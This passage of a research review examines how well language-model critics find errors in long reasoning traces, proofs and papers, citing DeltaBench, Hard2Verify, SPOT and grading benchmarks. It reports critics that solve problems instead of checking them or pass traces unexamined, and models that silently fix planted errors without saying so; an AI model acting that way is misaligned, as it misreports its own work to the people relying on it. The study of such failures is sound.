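It was not the wider range of subjects. In mathematics alone, o1-mini still trailed GPT-4o by 12 points, and R1 trailed V3 by 3.

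The change of metric doesn't fully explain the reversal either. He and colleagues also scored seven of the models on finding the first error, as ProcessBench does. R1 got 29.9% right, V3 31.7%, GPT-4o 36.9% and GPT-4-turbo 57.0%. They did not report this figure for o1-mini. The selection of traces probably mattered more, since almost all DeltaBench traces are flawed. On ProcessBench, a critic that solves the problem and gets the same answer has good reason to pass the solution, and it gets credit if the solution is sound. On DeltaBench, the critic may discover that the answer is wrong, but it still has to search 16 sections for the cause. However, o1-mini also led GPT-4o by 30 points in locating errors in flawed Omni-MATH solutions, so the selection of traces can explain only part of the reversal.

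The labels and the division into sections could have lowered a careful critic's score. Annotators marked whether a section contained an error, with no separate category for errors that a later section corrects, so a critic that did not flag a corrected error would miss a section labeled as wrong. This is more of a risk in traces that end with a correct answer, though, and few of these do. GPT-4 divided the traces into sections and GPT-4-turbo scored highest, but people wrote the labels, so any resulting advantage for OpenAI's models should be small.

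Every critic did worse on longer traces. F1 was markedly lower on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on traces of 1,000 to 3,000, though the step scorers, which judge one section at a time, were steadier. Longer traces usually come from harder problems, so length alone may not be the cause. Chat models declined too, so length does not explain why reasoning-trained critics fell behind them.

The most likely explanation is that many of the reasoning-trained critics did not do the task. He et al. sorted the failures of weak critics by cause and found that the R1-Distill models tended to answer the question instead of checking the trace, while R1 and o1-preview often ignored the instructions. o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking frequently declared a trace correct without examining it closely. GPT-4o always followed the instructions and was rarely overconfident in this way.

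Other researchers have seen the same behaviour. Khalifa and colleagues found that open reasoning models often solved the problem when asked to check a solution. Phan and colleagues saw this on BIG-Bench Mistake, where the critic must find the wrong step in a chain of reasoning, and added "Do NOT solve the problem" to their prompt. A long trace may make the behaviour worse because it looks like the critic's own unfinished working, so the critic continues it. No one has tested this idea on DeltaBench by changing only the prompt, which would be a simple check.

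### What newer evidence adds

Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence against a general weakness. They had three models label every step of long mathematics traces under the propagation and cessation rules, then asked people with degrees to check the labels. A label counted as right only if both the verdict and the reason made sense.

| Model | Kind | Labels that people accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
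| o1 | reasoning | 96.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | chat | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o | chat | 66.8 |

These traces average 5,376 tokens for MATH problems and 12,908 for AIME problems, about as long as those in DeltaBench. The results for step scorers on the same set imply that at most 62% of the steps were correct, so GPT-4o did little better than a critic that accepts everything. o1's lead is too large to dismiss, but the method probably inflates it, because the checkers read the model's verdict and explanation before deciding, and a persuasive explanation from o1 could sway them. DeltaBench's annotators wrote their labels without seeing a critic's verdict.

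The two studies also gave their critics different tasks. Yang and colleagues gave their models explicit rules for corrected errors and asked for a verdict on every step, so a model that only solved the problem would not have given a complete answer. This difference fits the explanation that the reasoning-trained critics in DeltaBench failed mainly because they did not follow the task.

Evidence from 2026 suggests the same but comes from other kinds of text. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that reasoning-trained models beat chat models of similar and even larger size on BIG-Bench Mistake and came close to the maximum on some of its tasks. Those tasks include sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, where a critic can check each step mechanically. Wang and colleagues designed their panel of gpt-oss-120B critics with long traces in mind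 but tested it on the finished proofs in Hard2Verify.

*ReasoningLens* (2026) introduces LensBench, a benchmark of long traces with planted errors. GPT-5.4 first discards traces in which it finds errors, then rewrites passages in the rest to plant errors of chosen types. The location of each planted error is therefore known, and the types are better balanced than in natural long traces, where most errors fall into a few types. However, GPT-5.4 may have missed errors in the traces it kept, and planted errors may be easier to find than those a model makes because it misunderstood the problem.

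False alarms also spread further in a long trace. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that helps people diagnose errors in traces. Of the sound steps the tool wrongly flagged, it classified 44.48% as consequences of an earlier error. In the worst cases, it rejected a correct early statement and then a long run of later steps. Khalifa and colleagues saw something similar in ThinkPRM, but the critic's first mistake can affect many more steps in a long trace.

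None of this work repeats the DeltaBench test with current critics, so the claim that reasoning training gives no advantage on long traces still rests on models from 2024 and early 2025. o1's scores on the traces from Yang and colleagues suggest that the claim was already too broad when He and colleagues made it. No similar evidence challenges their finding that critics get worse as traces get longer.

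### Models judging their own traces

He and colleagues also compared how well three models judged their own traces and other models' traces. All three did worse on their own, and DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop, 36%. This must be a relative drop, because R1's overall F1 was only 28.4. For example, if it had an F1 of 30 on other models' traces, it would have about 19 on its own.

One possible reason is that some models make errors that are harder to find. Calculation errors, which critics find most easily, made up 17.9% of QwQ-32B-Preview's errors but only 3.1% of R1's, so any critic might do worse on R1's traces. But QwQ-32B-Preview also did worse on its own traces, even though its errors should have been easier to find. This suggests that models are worse at judging their own work, as Lu and colleagues later found for finished answers.

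### Step scorers built for long traces

Most step scorers were trained on finished solutions, and they are less accurate when a solution contains a corrected error. Yang and colleagues built two sets of solutions that all end in the right answer, one in which every step is right and one in which the model makes a mistake and corrects it. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B judged 98% of the first set correctly and 88% of the second. Skywork-PRM-7B fell from 93% to 59%, and Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B from 79% to 27%.

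They then trained a new 7B scorer on 1.7 million labelled steps. They used a reasoning-trained model as the judge, with the propagation and cessation rules in its prompt, because sampling completions would have taken a lot of compute and been unreliable. Eight completions for each of about a million steps took 23,040 GPU hours, and two different completing models gave the same label to only 79% of steps, with less agreement on longer solutions. They had also trained the generator to mark off its own steps, each a complete piece of reasoning.

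On individual steps, the new scorer had an ordinary F1 of 82.8, with "correct" as the positive class, compared with 76.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Accepting every step would score about 76, so the older scorer had almost no ability to detect errors in these traces. The comparison somewhat favours the new scorer, because o1 helped label both the training data and the test steps.

Labels after the first error improved the scorer's picks only slightly. When Yang and colleagues trained on the same solutions without the steps after the first error, the scorer's top pick from 64 solutions to a MATH problem was correct 78.0% of the time, compared with 79.2% with the full labels. Adding more solutions to make up for the lost labels closed the gap, so on this test the later steps were useful mainly as extra data. However, checking the final answer of the chosen solution is a poor test of whether a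 scorer recognises corrections, and Yang and colleagues did not report step-level F1 for these versions.

In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) first tested how well existing scorers select training data. They had four scorers rate 59,000 traces from a Gemini model, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct separately on the 1,000 traces each scorer rated highest. The resulting models solved between 67.8% and 77.0% of MATH500, compared with 78.8% for a model trained on 1,000 human-chosen traces and 68.4% for one trained on 1,000 random traces. The best of the four scorers, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, did slightly better when it rated only the finished response that follows each trace.

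Their own scorer learned from a reward with three parts for each step of the trace. The first measures how similar the step is in meaning to the corresponding step of the finished response. The second is GPT-4o's judgement of the step's logic, and the third measures how well the step follows from the one before. A weighted average combines the three, and the weights favour whichever part is highest:

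step reward = Σ wₖrₖ, where wₖ = exp(rₖ) / Σ exp(rⱼ)

Suppose a step scores 0.8 for similarity, 0.2 for logic and 0.5 for coherence. With weights of 0.44, 0.24 and 0.32, its reward is 0.56, more than the plain average of 0.5. A step with bad logic can therefore earn a moderate reward if it resembles the finished response. If the response repeats an error from the trace, the step containing that error scores higher for similarity.

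A separate reward covers the whole trace. GPT-4o extracts the trace's general strategy, another model tries to solve the problem several times by following it, and the reward is the share of attempts that succeed. This in effect measures the quality of the strategy, regardless of how well the trace carried it out.

Fine-tuning on the 1,000 traces that this 7B scorer rated highest gave 84.8% on MATH500, 6 points above the human selection, so the scorer is clearly useful for choosing training data. Zou and colleagues tested it on the results of training and on picking answers, but they neither tested it on locating errors nor designed its reward for that. There is better evidence that Yang and colleagues' scorer can locate errors in a trace.

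### Errors planted in a model's own trace

In the March 2026 study discussed earlier, Phan and colleagues planted arithmetic errors in models' reasoning traces. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The altered trace adds 3 and 4 to get 6, and the model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, continues its reasoning from there to 10 eggs and $20. Its final answer instead uses 3 + 4 = 7 and gives $18, without mentioning the change.

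Memory of the published problems does not explain this, because the models still silently recovered in 49% to 72% of cases after GPT-5 rewrote the problems with new numbers and settings. When the trace stopped right after the planted error, they recovered in 67% to 81% of the original problems.

To connect this with the ability to criticise, they compared the models' internal activations in runs that recovered from a mistake with those in normal runs. The average difference gives a direction, which they call the critique vector. Adding this vector to the activations while the models did the first-error task on ProcessBench raised F1 by 2.1 to 2.4 points for all four models, and subtracting it lowered F1 by 1.8 to 4.9 points. On BIG-Bench Mistake, adding it raised F1 by 1.2 to 7.5 points.

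In both tests, the models judged reasoning they had not written, and most gains were small. The results suggest that models recover from their own mistakes and detect errors in other solutions partly through the same internal mechanism. But part of the vector may reflect only the presence of a corrupted trace, because a classifier trained to recognise recovered runs also picked out about two thirds of the runs that had not recovered.

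The study does not show that a model can find errors in another model's long trace. The planted errors are in simple sums within easy problems, so a model can fix one by adding again without noticing the mistake. The model in the study also writes the final answer itself, while a critic has to name the faulty step. The models almost never recovered silently from natural errors, as the earlier figures showed.

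The results do affect trace labeling. When a model recovers silently, a wrong trace ends in a right answer, so checking the answer doesn't show whether the trace is correct. Silent recovery also undermines labels from sampled completions. Xie and colleagues tried to repair those labels by having a judge look for completions that openly revise the step in question. If the completing model recovers silently, as these models did, the judge has no revision to find and the wrong step keeps its good label.

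## Errors that strong reasoning critics still miss

The errors that strong critics miss tend to come from strong generators. Many are omissions, such as a case that a proof never considers, and an omission may leave no false statement for the critic to find.

### Errors made by strong generators

The best evidence on how the generator affects detection comes from Zhou and colleagues' tests of 15 models. Strong generators fail mostly on hard problems, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of generator strength with that of problem difficulty. To avoid this, the researchers kept only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, and took one wrong solution to each problem from each generator. In this comparison, as mentioned earlier, Qwen2.5-72B's detection rate fell from 68% on Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions to 17% on Qwen3-32B's. Nearly every critic showed the same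 trend, in all three subject areas.

Long reasoning did not remove the effect, although the decline looks less steep in the published charts for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, the only reasoning-trained critics in the study. Neither is a leading model of 2026.

When the share of wrong solutions a critic catches falls from 68% to 17%, the critic becomes nearly useless as a filter. For example, if a generator is right 60% of the time and the critic accepts 95% of its right solutions, about 82% of accepted solutions are right at the 68% catch rate. At 17%, about 63% are right, barely more than the 60% without a critic.

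In Zhou and colleagues' tests, filtering helped weak and medium generators most. On one group of fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. Strong generators gained at most about 10 points, and filtering with GPT-4o helped them little more than filtering with Qwen2.5-7B.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the trend to weak generators making visible mistakes that strong ones seldom make. To test this, they had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers. These surface errors became rarer as the generators got stronger.

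When a solution contains one mistake and every later step follows from it, a critic has only one chance to notice a flaw. If the critic notices any given visible flaw 30% of the time, it would catch this solution 30% of the time. It would catch a solution with three visible flaws 66% of the time, assuming its chances of noticing each one are independent.

The study may overstate the effect for two reasons. First, GPT-4.1-mini is a chat model reading other models' solutions, so it may have found fewer surface errors in strong generators' work partly because those errors are harder to see. Second, if the reference answer to a problem is wrong, every generator appears to fail and the problem stays in the comparison. A strong generator's "wrong" solution may then be right, and a critic that accepts it is marked wrong. Zhou and colleagues used several programs and models to match answers, but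 none of these can correct a wrong reference answer.

In Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues found that critics had more trouble finding errors in Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions than in GPT-5's, even though GPT-5 wrote more fully correct solutions. This suggests that how hard a model's errors are to find doesn't depend only on how strong the model is.

### A claim proved at one point, and a missing case

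Pandit and colleagues also read the critiques that ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, one of the better open critics of its size, wrote for several olympiad problems. The model repeatedly accepted claims that were only partly justified. The paper describes two cases, both involving problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

In the first, from the 2023 shortlist, Gemini 2.5 Pro makes a general claim about polynomials but proves it for only one input. It then treats the two sides as identical and matches their coefficients. The human annotators rejected the step because the equation was "not a polynomial identity, so coefficients need not match". For example, x² and 2x are both 4 at x = 2 but have different coefficients. Matching coefficients is valid only if the two sides agree for every x, or at least at more points than the degree of the polynomials.

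Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning that it generalizes from one input to all inputs. Each part of the step looks normal on its own, since the equation holds at the chosen point and matching coefficients is a standard technique. Trying a second input would expose the mistake only if the general claim is false.

The second case, from the 2024 shortlist, asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum

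⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. The answer is the even integers. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to rule out all other numbers by writing α = m + β, with m a whole number and β a fraction. It considered odd m with β between 2/3 and 1, but left out even m with β between 0 and 1/3.

The missing case includes 0.2, with m = 0 and β = 0.2. For n = 5 the sum is 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, which is not a multiple of 5, so 0.2 is not a solution. The proof's conclusion about 0.2 is therefore correct, but the proof never covers this case. A critic that tests the conclusion on examples will find nothing wrong. To notice the gap, it has to list the possible cases itself and compare its list with the proof's.

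The annotators also objected to the same step's use of Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which describes how the fractional parts of an irrational number's multiples spread evenly between 0 and 1. They wanted the solution to state which estimate it took from the theorem and how it chose n. Seed-OSS-36B did not flag these omissions either.

These two cases come from one critic that catches only a little over a third of the flawed steps in Hard2Verify. Pandit and colleagues do not count the missed errors of this kind or report whether GPT-5 missed the same two.

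Newer critics still differ in whether they catch missing assumptions. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that compares human and model graders on university-level proofs, includes a proof about a graph drawn in the plane and its dual, the graph with one vertex for each region of the drawing. The argument requires the graph to be connected, but the proof never assumes this. (For example, taking the dual twice gives back the original graph only if that graph is connected.) A human expert gave the proof 0.5 out of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 0.9 and praised its structure, while GPT-5.2 Pro found the missing assumption. One proof can't show how often either model misses such a gap, but it shows that at least one model released since Hard2Verify can find one.

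### How often critics and people notice an omission

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how often people and models notice an omission in a very different field, moral judgements about everyday scenes. Each scene was presented as an image with a short text. GPT-4V wrote step-by-step reasoning for 400 scenes, and GPT-5.2 and two human annotators checked that it was free of errors. The researchers then edited most of the reasoning texts to add one flaw: an omitted premise, a contradiction, or a made-up detail.

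In one study, 800 online workers each read one text and judged whether its reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Six vision-language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then did the same task and also had to name the type of error.

| Text shown | People who reported an error (%) | Errors the models detected (%, lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 70–94 |
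| Made-up detail | 66.3 | 50–88 |
| Omitted premise | 39.4 | 30–68 |
| No flaw | 15.5 | – |

Omissions were the hardest flaw for people and for every model to detect. People reported an error in 39.4% of texts with an omission, but they also reported one in 15.5% of texts with nothing wrong (last row), so some of the 39.4% were probably lucky guesses.

Asking again did not help much. In a smaller test with 50 texts of each kind and five attempts at each text, the models flagged contradictions every time and made-up details 95.6% of the time, but omissions only 28.4% of the time. They missed 58% of the omissions on all five attempts, so accepting an objection from any of the five runs would not have caught these.

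The wording of the prompt mattered far more. The researchers compared three prompts:

| Prompt | Omissions caught (%) | False alarms on texts with no flaw (%) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General question about errors | 31 | 20 | 45 |
| List of the error types | 79 | 20 | 79 |
| Focus on omissions | 90 | 50 | 64 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The share of omissions caught rose from 31% to 79% with no extra false alarms. Park and colleagues conclude that a critic can catch more omissions only by raising more false alarms, but this is true only of the last step, from 79% to 90%. Much of the critic's weakness under the general prompt therefore seems to come from not treating an omission as an error, which a better prompt can fix.

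These figures may not apply to mathematics. Moral judgements about images have no agreed proof standard, and the researchers point out that readers may have thought some of the missing premises too obvious to state. Mathematicians also skip obvious steps, and benchmarks disagree on when a skipped step is an error. In mathematics too, though, missing premises should be harder to spot than contradictions or invented facts, because the reader has to supply them rather than find them in the text.

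The study also found that rewording texts to sound more confident, with phrases such as "without doubt", made people less likely to report an error, which matters to anyone who relies on people to check a critic's work. The share of people who reported an error was 40.5% for confident wording, 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. The effect was largest for omissions. GPT-5.2 also counted omissions as the most common error in reasoning that the six models wrote themselves, and two people checked a sample of its count. GPT-5.2 may have undercounted them, since it was one of the critics that had trouble detecting omissions.

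### Grading proofs

A grader has to find the errors in a proof and also decide how much they matter. Olympiad proofs, for example, earn between 0 and 7 points. The best models of 2025 were poor at this when they saw only the problem and the proof. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, which tests models under this condition by having them classify each proof as correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect. OpenAI's o3 did best, agreeing with the human category on 54.0% of proofs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 44.3%. Choosing at random would give 25%.

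Some of these mistakes are small, since "correct" and "almost correct" are close. The version of Google's Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad had the lowest average error in points, at 18.4% of the scale, or about 1.3 points out of 7. Neither figure shows whether the graders were too lenient or too harsh.

The same work reports a far more encouraging result for its automatic grader, which receives a reference solution and marking guidelines. The grader's average scores for 14 models correlated closely with those of human experts, at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. However, each average covers 30 problems, so errors on single proofs largely cancel out, and a grader that gave every proof one point too many would still have a perfect correlation. On individual proofs, the grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes penalized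 correct but unconventional solutions. The researchers recommend using it alongside human graders when individual grades matter.

Some later work has had better results with automatic grading. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) tested a system for writing olympiad proofs on the 30 advanced problems and found that automatic grades were highly consistent with grades from experts who did not know which system had written the proofs. It also notes that other projects have found automatic and expert grades to differ.

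In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and found less favourable results. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors, such as imprecise notation or a lemma used without justification, to lower each proof to a chosen grade. Two experts independently graded the resulting 48 proofs.

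The study measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point difference counts nine times as much as a one-point difference. The two experts' grades had a kappa of 0.76. They gave the same grade to 58% of the proofs and were within one point on 85%. The best model scored 0.53 without a reference solution. With a reference solution and marking scheme, every model was still below 0.70, a common minimum for automatic scoring in education.

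The table shows four of the models, each given the reference solution and marking scheme. "Bias" is the average number of points by which the model's grade exceeded the experts'. The last two columns show results for MABGrader, a method that Ospanov and colleagues designed.

| Model | Agreement, one run | Bias, one run | Agreement, MABGrader | Bias, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 | −0.69 | 0.66 | −0.60 |
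| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | +1.35 | 0.63 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | +1.73 | 0.57 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | +2.24 | 0.35 | +0.20 |

Three of the four models graded too generously, by 1.35 to 2.24 points out of 7. A model that gave a generous grade may have missed the planted error, or it may have found the error and taken off too few points, because the marking scheme deducts more for mistakes in the basic parts of a proof. The published results do not distinguish these cases, so they do not show how often the models detected the errors.

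MABGrader makes it harder for a model to settle on its first impression. The model writes the best case it can for each grade from 0 to 7, then acts as a judge and rates the fairness of one case at a time on a scale of 1 to 5. A multi-armed bandit, a standard rule for dividing effort between options, chooses which grade to examine next, favouring grades that have scored well or that the judge has rarely examined. Examining each grade once takes half of the 16 rounds. The method removed most of the leniency, although Qwen3.5-27B then graded about a point too low. This suggests that much of the leniency came from how the model arrived at a grade rather than from an inability to see the flaws. MABGrader needs a reference solution, so it can't help with a proof that no one has written before.

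The benchmark has only six problems, and the planted errors sit inside text that otherwise closely follows a published solution. Ospanov and colleagues also ran all the models with very little randomness in word choice, which may not suit reasoning-trained models. Still, the results are a reason not to trust a single model's grade for a single proof.

Model graders can also find an error but deduct too little for it. In its review of the graders' written explanations, *QEDBENCH* describes models that correctly identify a fatal algebraic mistake or a missing assumption but still award generous partial credit. A user who reads only the grade would conclude that the critic had missed the error.

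Graders can also be too harsh. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared a language model with graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants at grading students' proofs. The two groups of assistants agreed on the quality of a solution 86.67% of the time, while the model agreed with the graduates 67.33% of the time and with the undergraduates 62.67%. Disagreements between the assistants often arose because one of them had missed an error, but when the model disagreed with them, it had often found the error correctly and judged it more severely. The model also required students to spell out more of their reasoning, and sometimes marked them down for taking a different approach from the instructor's solution.

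Who wrote the proofs may explain why model graders were too harsh with students and too generous elsewhere. Students' errors are often visible, so the grader mainly has to judge how serious they are. A proof by a strong model, or a published proof with one planted flaw, looks complete, so the grader may miss the error. No study has tested this by giving the same grader both kinds of proof with matching errors.

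A grader can also get the overall score right but misidentify the errors. *GTBench* (2026) had human experts and a language model judge proofs in graduate-level graph theory. The model judged 82% of GPT-5's proofs correct, and the experts 81%. But on one topic the experts attributed most of the errors to invented claims, while the model attributed the same errors to the choice of a wrong algorithm. *GTBench* suggests that the model has trouble with subtle mistakes in definitions in long proofs. On connectivity problems, the experts named incomplete reasoning as one of the two main faults, and the model did not. On another topic the model cited incomplete reasoning and the experts did not, so the model does not always overlook gaps.

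Critics have come further at the easier task of judging a proof valid or invalid. In tests by Naik and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged a balanced accuracy of 87.7% on olympiad-level proofs. Ospanov and colleagues used different proofs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that critics in 2026 are much better at judging whether a proof is valid than at deciding how many points it deserves.

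### Errors in research papers

Research papers are longer than olympiad proofs, rely on specialist knowledge and contain figures. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark built from 83 papers in ten fields. The papers contain 91 errors that led to a correction or retraction, all acknowledged by the papers' authors. The largest groups are faulty equations or proofs (37), duplicated figures (27) and inconsistent data (18).

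A critic receives the whole paper, on average about 13,000 tokens and 18 images, and must list every error with its location. It gets credit for an error only if the location matches that of a known error and GPT-4.1 confirms that the two descriptions refer to the same error. The table shows results for seven models. Recall is the share of known errors that the model found, and precision is the share of its objections that matched a known error. The last column uses only the text of the papers and covers the 48 errors that a critic can find without looking at a figure.

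| Critic | Kind | Recall, all errors (%) | Precision, all errors (%) | Recall, text only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | reasoning | 21.1 | 6.1 | 25.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 10.1 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | reasoning | 6.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | chat | 5.8 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | chat | 6.0 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | – | – | 14.8 |
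| DeepSeek-V3 | chat | – | – | 1.9 |

Reasoning training made a large difference for DeepSeek, whose R1 and V3 models share a base, but switching on long reasoning made almost none for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All the critics raised many false alarms. For every objection by o3 that matched a known error, about 15 did not. Son and colleagues assume that the known errors are the only ones in the papers, so finding a new, genuine error lowers a critic's precision. They checked some outputs with experts and think this is rare.

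Average scores hide large differences between types of error. With four attempts at each paper, o3 found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 36.4%, while the other models that Son and colleagues compared stayed below 5%. GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated figures and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on found 33.3%, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found none.

A year later, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model on only SPOT's equation and proof errors in mathematics and computer science (29 errors in 26 papers). Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single run, and PAT, Google's reviewing system built on the same model, found 89.7%.

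PAT divides a paper into overlapping sections and gives the denser ones more compute. Separate reviewers then check each section, with the whole paper available for context, and a final stage merges their reports and uses web search to remove objections based on invented theorems or papers. Jayaram and colleagues chose this design over running a critic many times because repeated runs add false alarms. In their example, each run raises ten objections and has a 10% chance of finding the critical error. Ten runs would give the user about 100 objections to read and, if the runs were independent, would still miss the error about 35% of the time.

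A paper on dual Banach spaces, a topic in functional analysis, relied on a false claim that certain maps never increase size in a strong technical sense. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the claim in a single run. PAT, with its extra checking, built a counterexample, which showed that the main theorem failed.

Critics have improved since 2025, but by less than it appears. Jayaram and colleagues compare their results with o3's 21.1%, which covers every type of error in SPOT, including the duplicated figures that o3 never found. On equations and proofs alone, o3 found 62.6% when given four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues' grader also accepts any logically equivalent description of an error, whereas SPOT required a matching location, although one of the researchers checked each of the grader's decisions. The 55.2% is based on only 29 errors, so its margin of error is about 18 points either way. The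 papers date from 2024, so a 2026 model may have seen the retraction notices in training, and PAT's web search could also have found them.

Jayaram and colleagues report no precision for either system, so the test does not show whether false alarms have gone down. Their trials at two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, give some idea. An earlier version of PAT reviewed more than 4,700 submissions before the deadline, and some authors answered a survey.

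| Survey answer | STOC, 124 responses (%) | ICML, 733 responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PAT found a theoretical error that took over an hour to fix | 11.6 | 35.4 |
| The feedback was mostly or entirely factual | 55.8 | 64.8 |

The errors were significant, and one author described a simple bug that had gone unnoticed for months and took seven or eight pages of new material to fix. But more than a third of the respondents at each conference did not rate the feedback as mostly factual, and one of their most common complaints was that it wrongly claimed a proof was incorrect. Authors who found PAT useful were probably more likely to respond, so the true share of unreliable reviews may be higher.

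Jayaram and colleagues left out figure errors, so their results don't show whether newer reasoning models can now spot a duplicated image. Neither SPOT nor the PAT test covers program code, where the chat models in *JudgeBench* were worse at judging solutions than at writing them.

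## Putting a critic to use: prompts, false alarms and cost

A critic's benchmark score applies to one prompt, one mix of sound and flawed solutions, and one set of models that wrote them. People who deploy a critic usually change all three, and they also have to decide whether checking is worth the compute.

### How to ask for the verdict

To find the first error, a user can ask the critic for it directly, or ask for a label on every step and take the first step labelled wrong. Pandit and colleagues tried both with 23 prompted critics on Hard2Verify. Asking for a label on every step raised balanced F1 for 12 critics and lowered it for 11.

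The table shows what changed for six of the critics, with counts calculated from the published scores. Each cell gives the result of the direct question first, then the result of labelling every step.

| Critic | Balanced F1 | Sound solutions accepted (of 42) | First errors located (of 158) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 → 75.7 | 33 → 36 | 99 → 107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 → 62.8 | 22 → 34 | 83 → 81 |
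| gpt-oss-20B | 45.3 → 57.8 | 22 → 38 | 63 → 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.3 → 38.6 | 34 → 41 | 41 → 38 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 45.2 → 33.6 | 37 → 41 | 48 → 32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.3 → 11.9 | 39 → 41 | 19 → 10 |

Gemini's whole gain came from fewer false alarms. It accepted 12 more sound solutions and located two fewer errors. Seed-OSS-36B also accepted more sound solutions, but it missed a third of the errors it had located before.

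Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling every step makes a critic look more closely at each one, which helps strong critics and can hurt weak ones. The counts suggest a simpler explanation, that the format mostly makes critics more lenient. Of the 23 critics, 19 accepted more sound solutions when they labelled every step, and the strongest missed few or no additional errors. The wording of the direct prompt may contribute, because asking for "the first incorrect step" hints that there is one, although the prompt also allows the answer −1.

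Pandit and colleagues advise testing both formats on each critic. If the results are close, labeling every step is more useful, because one reply gives the first error, the verdict on the whole solution and a list of other steps to check.

The prompt should also state what counts as an error. The Hard2Verify annotators rejected steps that lacked support and proofs that left out a case. The critics' prompts include neither rule and define an incorrect step as one that has wrong content, contradicts earlier steps or builds on an earlier error. A critic that passed an incomplete argument may therefore have been following its instructions. In tests by Park and colleagues, critics of moral reasoning caught far more omissions when the prompt listed the types of error. Someone checking proofs could try listing missing cases and theorems applied without checking their assumptions.

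### What a flag is worth

Suppose a critic catches 90% of flawed solutions and accepts 90% of sound ones, and that one solution in ten is flawed. Out of 1,000 solutions, 100 are flawed and the critic flags 90 of them. The other 900 are sound, and it flags 90 of those too, so half of its flags are false alarms.

If f is the share of solutions that are flawed, D the error-detection rate and A the acceptance rate, the share of flags that are right is

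precision = fD / [fD + (1 − f)(1 − A)]

The table works through five invented cases, each with 1,000 solutions.

| Flawed solutions | Detection rate (%) | Acceptance rate (%) | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right (%) | Accepted solutions that are flawed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 30 | 90 | 30 | 90 | 25 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 30 | 98 | 30 | 18 | 63 | 7.4 |
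| 500 | 90 | 90 | 450 | 50 | 90 | 10.0 |
| 500 | 30 | 90 | 150 | 50 | 75 | 43.8 |

In the second row, three out of four flags are false, and filtering raises the share of sound solutions only from 90% to 92%. For that gain, the user discards 90 sound solutions and pays for 1,000 critiques. Detection is just as weak in the third row, but the critic rarely flags sound solutions, so most of its flags are correct.

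This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because so many of their solutions are flawed. In Hard2Verify, 158 of the 200 solutions are flawed, and GPT-5 was right in 148 of the 154 cases where it flagged a whole solution. If only one solution in ten were flawed, and GPT-5 still caught the same share of flawed solutions and wrongly flagged the same share of correct ones, it would raise about 94 true flags and 129 false ones per 1,000 solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, which had a much lower balanced F1, would raise about 59 true flags and 21 false ones. A user who has time to read only a few flagged solutions might do better with Claude Sonnet 4.

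That comparison depends on very little data, because Claude rejected one of the 42 sound solutions. Its actual false-alarm rate could be from under 0.1% to nearly 13%, so out of 900 sound solutions it might wrongly flag one or more than 100.

The Hard2Verify annotators took an average of 90 minutes to mark a solution. At that rate, people would also need 270 hours to check the 180 flags in the first row, and half of that time would go to correct solutions. A second critic could check the flagged solutions first. If it had the same rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 81 true flags and 9 false ones. Real critics often make the same mistakes, so it would save less time than this.

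### A hand-marked sample from the generator in use

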